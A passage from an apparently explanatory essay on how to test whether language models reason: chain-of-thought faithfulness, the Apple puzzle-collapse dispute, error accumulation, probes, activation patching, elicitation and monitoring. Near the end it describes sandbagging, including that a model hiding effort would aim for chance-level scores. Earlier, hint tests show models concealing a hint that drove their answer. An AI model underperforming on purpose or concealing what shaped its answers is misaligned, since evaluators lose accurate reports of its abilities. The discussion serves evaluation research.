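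Making a model answer after each step gives more direct evidence of when it settles on an answer. Using this method, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically switch from short-lived guesses to one stable, confident answer, often in a single step, and then continue writing. Stopping the models at the switch shortened the text by up to 55 per cent with negligible loss of accuracy. This implies that much of the text after the switch is unnecessary for reaching the answer, but the text before it may well contribute.

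### Consistency and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. In 2024 Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argued that the usual tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency. These tests compare one output with another, such as the answer before and after an edit to the explanation, and do not examine the process inside the model.

In the vaccine case, a model might answer no to any two-digit temperature and explain each time that the reading was above the limit. With a limit of 8, its explanations and answers would always agree. If the tester changed 15 to 5 in the explanation, the answer might switch. The model would pass as self-consistent even though it had never compared the reading with the limit.

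The objection is sound against anyone who infers from such a pass that the explanation is accurate. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the text affects the answer, because changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes tests that directly. Some researchers prefer the narrower claim. Du and colleagues cite Levy and colleagues' proposal to treat the chain of thought as part of the computation, stored outside the model, rather than as a description of it. They also cite findings that the text tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

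Hint tests detect a different fault, incomplete explanations. In the tests Du and colleagues describe, an experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that an expert favours option B. Models often adopt the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Because the hint changed the answer, an explanation that leaves it out is at best incomplete. Experimenters can detect this omission without examining the model's internals. Showing that an explanation is complete would take more evidence, and tests of internal representations may help.

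### If the text is not the reasoning

Quanta Magazine describes two experiments in which a model's performance did not depend on the meaning of its reasoning text. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A group at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, a member of the group, told the magazine that nothing guarantees the text is meaningful.

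These results count against the claim that the sentences a model writes are its reasoning. They do not show that there was no reasoning, since the models still got the answers right. If a model solves a problem after writing only dots, it must have done whatever the problem required in its internal calculations. It might have drawn inferences there or retrieved something similar from its training, and neither experiment shows which.

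Kambhampati's own hypothesis is that the text helps a model retrieve something useful from what it absorbed during training, much as a person may mumble to jog her memory. If so, the text could have a large causal effect on the answer without being a chain of inferences. Finding that the steps influence the answer therefore does not establish reasoning, just as finding that they have no effect does not rule it out.

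Changing a problem's surface details tests more directly whether a model is using inference or retrieval, because unfamiliar problems should impair retrieval more than inference. The failures on the problem about Alice's brothers fit retrieval quite well. Newer models' resilience to surface changes fits inference better, unless their training covered similar changes. Researchers still dispute how to interpret failures on longer puzzles, as in the debate over *The Illusion of Thinking*.

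### Ten provers and a necessary ability

"Necessary" can also describe a relation between two abilities. In *On Compositional Learning Behaviours in Formal Mathematics*, Denamganaï (2026) claims that the ability to learn unfamiliar symbols from a few examples and understand new combinations of them is "necessary but not sufficient" for solving the hardest problems in formal mathematics. In his test, a speaker describes three words, such as "piano", "swimming" and "aubergine", with three numbers from a code. The code stays the same throughout a series of games and changes with each new series. After some examples from a series, the model has to judge whether new messages match new sets of words. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

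He gave this test to ten language models that write mathematical proofs for a program to check, and compared their scores with published results on miniF2F, a set of 244 problems.

| Prover | New symbols | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 30.4 | 88.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 50.0 | 84.6% |
| Kimina-Prover | 94.8 | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 100.0 | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 79.6 | 75.6% |
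| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 10.6 | 60.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 16.3 | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 13.8 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 12.0 | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1 | 0.0 | 46.1% |

His first analysis adds up how far each model's mathematics score exceeds its score for new symbols, and compares this total with the totals from every possible pairing of the two columns. The result was just short of significance (p = 0.052). The method also assumes, for no obvious reason, that 50 on one scale corresponds to 50 on the other. Seven of the ten models scored higher in mathematics than their scores for new symbols would supposedly allow.

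Denamganaï attributed the result to the easier problems and then looked only at which models scored above 75 per cent. The five models that did also had the five highest scores for new symbols. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, and only this one gives a total that high, so p is 1/252, or 0.004. The paper also gives 0.012 for the same comparison, but the table supports 0.004.

He formed this second hypothesis after the first test had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The result also depends on the cut-off. Any cut-off between 61 and 75 per cent gives the same two groups, but one at 83 per cent leaves three models in the top group. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 23 have a total at least as high as theirs, which gives a p-value of 0.19.

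Even a convincing p-value would show only that the two scores go together more closely than chance would explain, not that the ability is necessary. A single strong prover without the ability would refute the claim of necessity. The best prover in the table, which scored 30.4 for new symbols, might be one, but Denamganaï did not set a minimum score in advance for having the ability. The claim would survive if the minimum were 20 but fail if it were 50.

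The table also supports sufficiency as well as it supports necessity, because every model that scored above 30 for new symbols is in the top group for mathematics. Denamganaï calls the ability "not sufficient" because the model with a perfect score for new symbols comes fourth within that group. This shows that the ability does not determine a model's rank, but it is consistent with the ability being sufficient to reach the top group.

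The five top provers are a small sample, and not a random one, because two belong to one family and two to another. Even if the sample were random, up to 45 per cent of the other top provers could lack the ability without any such prover appearing among the five. The top five are also generally newer than the bottom five, four of which share a base model or descend from one another. Denamganaï tests whether size explains the pattern and finds no evidence that it does, but better training could have improved both scores. He acknowledges this and calls the evidence for necessity correlational.

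The ability scores depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 0 with no worked examples and 74 with ten. If it had been tested only without examples, it would have looked like a strong prover that lacked the supposedly necessary ability. The weaker provers might likewise have scored low because the prompts didn't suit them.

A better test would be to train copies of one prover to be better or worse at learning new symbols, changing their other skills as little as possible, and compare them on the 80 competition problems in miniF2F. Denamganaï proposes training experiments as the next step. If a copy that could no longer learn new symbols still solved the hard problems, the ability would not be necessary. If every such copy failed, the claim that the ability is necessary would be much stronger, though another kind of prover might still solve them without it.

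## When does a failed test not show that the process is missing?

One of Denamganaï's provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, scored 0 for new symbols without worked examples and 74 with ten. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked the ability, when the prompt was at fault. A failed test shows that the process was missing or at least one auxiliary assumption was false, but it doesn't show which.

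Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis on its own, and W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in 1951. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that no further planet was pulling on it, and calculated where such a planet would have to be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later blamed another unknown planet for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

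How much a failed test counts against the process, and how much against the tester's assumptions about the test, depends on how sure she was of each beforehand. Suppose she is 50 per cent sure that a model has the process and 90 per cent sure of her assumptions. If the assumptions hold, every model with the process passes, and so do 60 per cent of those without it. If they don't hold, every model fails. A failure then lowers the probability of the process from 0.50 to 0.18 and that of the assumptions from 0.90 to 0.64. If she had been only 60 per cent sure of the assumptions, the failure would count mostly against them, lowering their probability to 0.23 and that of the process only to 0.38.

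### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence and performance in language. A speaker's competence is her knowledge of the grammar. Her performance also depends on memory, attention and interruptions, so she can lose track of a long sentence and still know the grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that such comparisons are fair only if both work under similar constraints.

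*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024) name three kinds of factor that can make a language model perform below its competence. Auxiliary task demands are things the test requires besides the process, such as a strict answer format. Computational limitations include too little room to work out an answer, which held back Gemma-4-31B when it had to give probabilities without reasoning first. Mechanistic interference occurs when something else inside the model disrupts the process. For example, a strong association between vaccines and 8 degrees might override a correct comparison with a limit of 20 degrees.

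Language models are known to have difficulty counting the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception. A model receives text as tokens, which may be "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. The failure is therefore poor evidence about whether the model can count.

Millière and Rathkopf accuse many evaluators of two forms of anthropocentric bias. The first is assuming that a model's failure always means it lacks the competence being tested. The second is assuming that if a model does as well as people but by a different method, its method does not generalise.

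The first charge is fair against an evaluator who never looks for interfering factors. But we rely on evidence when we excuse people's mistakes. We excuse a tired accountant's mistake because she adds correctly when rested, and we should excuse a model's failure in the same way once somebody has found conditions in which it succeeds.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. The Apple researchers chose puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules.

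| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Approximate point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
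| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one | Grows roughly in proportion to n | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them a solution procedure in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

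Using this as a necessary-condition test assumes that a system which solves small puzzles by a general procedure will also solve large ones. This holds only if the large puzzles have solutions, the system has room to write them out, and it rarely makes an error on any one step. Critics have challenged each of these assumptions.

### Puzzles without a solution and answers without room

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues were impossible. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these puzzles rather than enlarge the boat, which they say would change the puzzle's structure. They reply that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can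 be solved.

That reply holds for the models they tested, but not for reasoning models in general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It had little trouble with up to three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably ferried 100 pairs with a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Ferrying 100 pairs is easier than it sounds, because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over, without separating any actor from their agent. The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much planning the puzzle takes.

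One objection is that models fail the Tower of Hanoi test because they run out of room to write the solution. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough to list the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12. But the models' accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that this is far below the limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, and quotes an output in which a model writes that it will stop "to avoid making this too long".

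Early stopping may explain some failures, but not the typical one. A list that is merely cut short contains no wrong moves, but with ten disks the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time from the current position, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided both objections by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with no more than eight disks.

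Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could supply the procedure, but they could have done so from recall, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether models could carry the procedure out. They had already tried putting it in the prompt, and performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

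The matching result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence. The supplied procedure tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so following it takes far more steps than the solution. It would have been sensible for a model to ignore the procedure and look for a better way.

### Small errors in long solutions

A sound procedure can fail through random slips as well as by running out of room. Suppose a Tower of Hanoi solver knows the correct method but has an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each move. Its chance of completing n moves is 0.99ⁿ, which is 73 per cent for five disks and 8 per cent for eight. Accuracy collapses because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the solver's method stays the same.

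Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the models fail because they choose their words partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This doesn't rule out slips, because the most probable token can also be wrong. Repeated attempts also add little, because a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer every time and there is only one standard eight-disk puzzle.

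Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent slips fit the data badly and proposed another account. As a language model works through a text, it has to attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. Tiny errors in this step add up over the length of the task, and the model produces a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. If c is the length of the task, they predict an accuracy of

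a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of directions in which an error can lead, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares the two kinds of error, taking c as the number of moves and setting r to 1/10,000 for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Independent 1% slips | Accumulating error |
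|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 1% |

The scores in the last column are almost perfect and then fall steeply, the same pattern that Shojaee and colleagues reported. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. They fitted r and q separately to each curve, and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The results are therefore better evidence that errors accumulate than that they accumulate exactly as the formula describes. One of the tasks was reversing a list, and few people would blame a failure at that on missing insight.

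A model that follows an algorithm can still fail abruptly on harder puzzles, because errors accumulate over the steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. It took abrupt drops in accuracy as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, reasoning that a model which really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. But the paper also estimates success on the Tower of Hanoi as the accuracy of one step raised to the power of the number of moves, and this estimate falls abruptly too. Gradual decline is therefore not necessary for following an algorithm, and its absence is not evidence that a model doesn't follow one.

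One observation by Shojaee and colleagues is harder to explain by length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made an error before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for 10, so the correct early moves are the same for both. Chance may explain a few such runs, but if the pattern is reliable, something about the larger puzzle made the model worse at moves it could otherwise make.

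A better design would show which part of the task the model gets wrong. *LEAD* (2026) describes one for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model has to write down the position after every move, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the pieces. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so errors can't build up over a long text.

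Newer models also have this problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on circuit problems of increasing depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at the shallowest setting and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6, but the performance of both collapsed at the deeper ones. Letting them write and run code largely prevented this. The collapse is good evidence that these models are unreliable over many steps on their own, but much weaker evidence that they use no general procedure at all.

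### The model that always answered yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes what looks like a complete failure. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. In half of the arguments, it did. In the other half, the researchers had made one change to the meaning of a valid conclusion, for example by adding or removing a "not". The model answered yes to all 1,200.

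The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell the valid arguments from the altered ones. The arguments came in 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training. It reached an AUC of 0.964.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid argument scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three valid arguments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three invalid ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The valid argument scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A system that says yes to every argument scoring above 0.35 gets five of the six right. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.1, it says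 yes to all six and gets only three right. AUC measures the ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold, so a system can rank arguments very well and still answer no better than chance.

The model failed the original test largely because its dividing line between yes and no was in the wrong place. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for NO as the next word from its score for YES. The difference was positive in every trial, so the model always said yes, but the difference tended to be larger for valid arguments, with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the dividing line from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, and letting it reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent. The original test had relied on the assumption that the model's scores would fall on both sides of its dividing line.

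The probe's score needs some discounting, because the probe may partly be detecting that an altered conclusion sounds odd. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. The premises mattered most where the researchers had swapped two roles but kept the same words, as in changing who did what to whom. In those cases, a probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. In a different task, following an ant around a grid, the model again always answered yes, but the probe did little better than chance on longer paths (0.581). The method therefore doesn't find hidden knowledge every time a model fails.

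A probe can detect a signal that the model does not use. The researchers train the probe with the correct answers, so it will pick up anything in the model's activity that correlates with validity, including by-products that have no effect on what the model writes. The gap between YES and NO is better evidence, because the model's answer depends on it directly. But it shows only that something related to validity affects the output, not that the model reached its answer by inference. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are correlational and that they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed.

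The study also found a failure in the marking. The 8-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 85 per cent, while the version half its size scored 93 per cent. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, the larger model wrote neither yes nor no. Treating whichever of the two words the model scored higher as its answer raised its accuracy to 94 per cent.

### Inferring absence from uneven success

Models rarely fail at everything, so critics often argue from a mix of successes and failures. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. Critics assume that a model with a given ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If the model fails one of these tasks, they conclude that we should be less confident that it has the ability, since the ability no longer best explains its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the model to a student who does well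 on her tutor's arithmetic tests but performs only at chance on everyone else's, so the tutor begins to wonder whether she has memorised his questions.

Critics mainly object that a failed test shows the ability is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the ability in place. People also fail in systematic ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "He's my son." They answer that the surgeon is the mother even when the riddle is changed so that the mother died. In both cases, a familiar question may trigger a learned answer too quickly.

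A mistake that people also make can't by itself show that a model lacks an ability people have. But Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less likely than models to miss the change in the riddle, and the comparison is weaker if people notice it far more often.

A critic who suspects that a model has memorised published test items will write new ones. If the new items differ from the published ones only in their names, the model has in a sense still seen them. If the critic demands items unlike anything in the training data, the standard may be too high even for people, whose performance also depends heavily on what they have met before. The critic therefore has to state how new an item must be.

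These objections are persuasive against a conclusion that rests on one striking failure. They are weaker against the puzzle about Alice's brothers, because GPT-4's success depended on which small numbers the puzzle contained, and the control questions had ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. A critic also needs to assume only that a system with the ability would usually, though not always, succeed as people do on items that differ in irrelevant ways. Repeated failure then makes it less likely that the system has the ability, but doesn't rule it out.

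### When the signature was never necessary

A system can also fail a test because the tester has mistaken a human habit for part of the process. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss this as the problem of specificity. People usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that calmly changes its mind has no beliefs. But even a chess computer may have beliefs if belief requires only making assertions or choosing between actions in a suitable way. A tester has to choose between such accounts before she can tell whether a missing behaviour matters, and she can't settle that choice by experiment.

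The Tower of Hanoi is a simpler case. People who understand the puzzle often explain it through subgoals, such as moving the top seven disks out of the way in order to move all eight. Another method uses no subgoals and alternates between two moves. The solver shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. If a tester took stated subgoals as the signature of solving the puzzle, a solver using this method would fail the test, even though the method works for any number of disks.

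The same example shows why she shouldn't simply drop the requirement. If she claims that the system plans ahead, subgoals or something like them may well be necessary, and the alternating method, which solves the task without planning, would rightly fail the test. Her mistake is using the same signature for both claims.

Someone who defends a model by saying that it reasons in its own way should also describe that way, so that the defence can be tested. The alternative process should produce its own recognisable pattern of behaviour. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver using the alternating method should be no more likely to make a mistake at any given step with eight disks than with three, and its rare mistakes should often consist of moving the smallest disk in the wrong direction.

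### What makes an excuse a good one?

A defender can answer any failure as von Osten did, by denying an auxiliary assumption. A company could say that its model was distracted, did not try because the question was trivial, or would have succeeded with a prompt that nobody has thought of. If every failure can be excused this way, no test can count as evidence that the process is missing. Popper accepted a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute.

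Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus met this standard because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. An excuse for a model's failure also needs a consequence that testers can check independently of that failure. The claim that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible is the best excuse in the dispute with Apple because it rests on a proof that doesn't depend on any model's results. The claim that models ran out of room to write out their answers implied that they should solve puzzles with up to 12 disks. They did not, so the excuse failed for the smaller sizes. The explanation for the model that always answered yes implied that moving the threshold between yes and no would fix its answers on logical structures that hadn't been used to choose the threshold, and it did.

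The most direct check is usually to remove the supposed obstacle, but the change must not supply the ability being tested or allow a shortcut. Worked examples might teach a model the task instead of revealing what it could already do. Villuri and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's scores on the same arguments with and without the examples. The examples shifted the scores overall but largely preserved their order (a rank correlation of 0.79), which suggests that they mainly moved the cutoff between the model's answers. Lawsen's request for a program instead of a long list of moves is less satisfactory, because the model could have recalled the program.

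An excuse for a failed test should also apply wherever its cause is present. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives words as multi-letter tokens, it should also miscount letters in other words it receives this way, and do better when someone types spaces between the letters. Citing tokens only for the words the model gets wrong doesn't explain its errors.

### When one success is enough

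When a tester asks whether a process is at work in a model, a failure is usually more informative than a pass. The opposite is true when she asks what the model is capable of. A model can break into a certain kind of computer system if it succeeds under at least some conditions. One break-in shows that it can, whatever process led to it, while a hundred failures don't rule out that another approach would have worked.

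In process-tracing terms, a capability test is a smoking-gun test. Its false-pass rate is close to zero if success by luck is practically impossible. A system is very unlikely to produce a correct list of 1,023 moves by luck, but it could easily guess the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The test's true-pass rate may be low, because a system that has the capability can easily fail to display it. A single success also doesn't show that the system is reliable, though reliability hardly matters for a danger that needs to occur only once.

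Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by varying the prompt, adding examples, allowing more attempts or providing tools. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look incapable. Judged only by its yes-or-no answers, Qwen3-0.6B seemed unable to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but four examples were enough to show that it could do so fairly well. When tools are available, evaluators must also decide whether their claim is about the model alone or the model with its tools. Shojaee and colleagues did not let models run code because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning, which is reasonable for a claim about process. An evaluator studying what damage a model could do should let it run code, since a real user would.

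A model might also withhold effort, which evaluators call sandbagging, because its instructions call for it or because its training rewarded low scores. The tester then cannot assume that the model tried, and better prompts may not help. Sandbagging sometimes shows up as a score below chance. A system that gets all 20 yes-or-no questions wrong has almost certainly distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones, since guessing would do this about once in a million attempts. But a score below chance need not be deliberate. When Villuri and colleagues told a larger model to answer with arbitrary letters instead of yes and no, one arrangement of the letters gave an AUC of 0.03, meaning the model ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The model had the information but had attached it to the wrong letters. A model that withheld effort more cleverly would aim for a score at chance, and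 its answers would then look the same as guesses.

The strength of a claim that a model cannot do a task depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for ways to make it succeed. She can report which prompts, tools and numbers of attempts she tried, and how much each improvement raised the score. If the last several improvements did not raise it, she has some reason to think that further ones would add little. If the score was still rising when she stopped, her result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

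## Can looking inside the model settle what behaviour cannot?

Two systems can give the same answer to every question and still work differently, as the people with Books B and C do in Levesque's summation room. An observer could tell them apart by looking inside the room, but not by giving them more sums. Researchers can look inside a language model if they have its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it calculates. They can record or change any internal value while the model processes a text.

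Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that behavioural tests need support from evidence about a model's internal workings. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people have beliefs of their own. In 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about false beliefs. Ullman then made small changes to the stories, and the models did much worse. Millière and Buckner argue that even if a model passed Ullman's versions, we could not draw the same conclusion about it as we would about a child. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that children have the ability, since it appears early, is specific to agents and can vary separately from general intelligence. For a model, the test's validity also depends on the algorithm that produces the answers.

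This is a good argument for wanting more than a test score, but a weaker one for looking inside the model, because much of the extra evidence about children also comes from their behaviour. The case for internal evidence depends on what the methods for examining a model's internals can show.

### Reading, removing and replacing

To build a probe, the tester runs the model on several hundred vaccine files and records its internal values at one stage of processing. She labels each record by whether the thermometer reading was above the limit and trains a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new files, the information is present at that stage.

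A model may contain information that it does not use. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which carry the information even though the pond does not use it.

In an ablation, the tester sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and checks whether the answers get worse. If they do, the part contributes to the answers, though one part often serves several functions. If they don't, another part may have taken over. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) describes a known case in the small model GPT-2. When a text says that Alice and Bob went to a shop and then breaks off at "Alice gave a book to", certain components favour "Bob" as the next word. Other components compensate when these are weakened, so the effect of removing them understates their normal contribution.

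A causal intervention replaces some of a model's internal values with others chosen to test a hypothesis. The most common version is activation patching. For example, a tester runs the model on a file with a limit of 20 degrees and a high of 15, the model answers yes, and she stores its internal values. She then changes the limit to 8, and the model answers no. She repeats this second run but replaces one component's values with those stored from the first. If the answer returns to yes, that component carries information that affects the answer.

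The tester already knew from the two files that the limit matters. The intervention also shows where it matters and, with a more specific hypothesis, can show how. In the summation room, all three books give the same sums, but tampering would affect each one differently. The person with Book C keeps a running total, so adding 1,000 to it would make the final answer 1,000 too high. The person with Book B works column by column and keeps no running total, but adding one to the digit carried into the hundreds column would make the answer 100 too high. Book A has no running total or carried digit to alter.

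Researchers formalise this idea as causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm, match its variables to groups of the model's internal values, and swap those values between runs. They score the match by the proportion of swaps after which the model does what the algorithm predicts.

Researchers have found general procedures by looking inside small networks. Millière and Buckner describe work by Nanda and colleagues on networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data, then developed a general procedure that turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. For a while they still did badly on new sums, so they would have failed a behavioural test even though the general procedure was already forming.

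Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It never received a picture of the board, but probes could recover the position from its internal values. When the researchers changed those values to match a different position, the predicted moves changed accordingly. This intervention comes closer than a probe alone to meeting the three conditions that Millière and Buckner take from philosophical theories of representation: an internal state must carry information about something, affect behaviour in a relevant way, and be capable of being wrong.

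Negative probe results also depend on auxiliary assumptions. Li and colleagues needed a complex probe to recover the board. Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple one worked if they trained it to distinguish "mine" from "the opponent's" pieces instead of black from white. A tester who tried only simple probes for colour might have concluded that the information was missing.

### Must we look beyond the text?

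In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use two proofs to argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell knowledge from plausible invention.

A model is asked about the findings of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. In world A the study exists, and an honest model should give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε. In world B it does not, and an honest model should decline with probability at least 1 − ε. The model receives only the question, which is the same in both worlds, so its probabilities must be the same too. If ε is 0.1, it would have to answer and decline with probability at least 0.9 each, which is impossible because the two would add up to more than 1. The same holds for any ε below 0.5.

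The proof is valid, but it has little to do with text. If nothing the model receives depends on which world it is in, its internal values are also the same in both worlds, so inspecting them would not help. But real models depend on the world through their training. For example, a model trained in a world where the study exists may have read about it.

The second proof lets the model consult documents. A supervisor rewards its answers but can do only a limited amount of checking. If an invented answer would take more checking than she can do in either world, she sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward. The reward for that answer therefore cannot teach the model to give it in one world and decline in the other. This leaves open whether the model could learn to decline on questions she can check and then also decline on those she can't. The proof also doesn't apply to a tester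 who writes the vaccine file herself, since she knows what it supports.

The experiments are more informative about how much text reveals. Across four families of models, stated confidence distinguished correct answers from invented ones with an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.36, where guessing gives 0.5. The models tended to state more confidence when they were making things up. A reliably reversed signal is still informative, although Mason and Anand treat this one as a failure of the text. A supervisor who treated high confidence as a warning would get AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72.

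Mason and Anand's preferred signal is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It reached an AUC of 0.757 across all the models and beat the text-based methods by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points at every checking budget they tried. The improvement is modest, and the signal is reversed for invented citations. They argue that a model under standard training can adjust its wording independently of its correctness, but not its entropy. This is an assumption about training, and it might fail if a developer rewarded a model for low entropy.

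Entropy is calculated from the model's output probabilities, which some providers release along with the text. An observer using these services can therefore get entropy without examining the model's internal values, though Mason and Anand exclude such services from their definition of text-only observation. A probe has to improve on entropy to justify the extra access.

### Checks on an internal signal

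Erramilli calls a probe redundant if it repeats what the prompt or the output probabilities already show. The probe was nearly redundant for the model that answered yes to every argument, because the gap between the model's scores for the two words already ranked the arguments fairly well. A tester can check for redundancy by making one set of predictions from the prompt and the output probabilities, and another from these plus the probe. The probe adds information only if the second set is better on cases she didn't use to build either.

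ObserverBench assesses whether internal measurements help people choose interventions or catch unsafe outputs. It does not test whether a model reasons, but its precautions are useful for studying that too. One is to confirm that the unedited model can do a task before studying how it does it. Erramilli required 95 per cent accuracy from Qwen2.5-7B on a copying task, but the model reached 92.97 per cent, so the run ended before anyone looked at the internal results. A second protocol used only prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right answer, so its findings apply only to those prompts.

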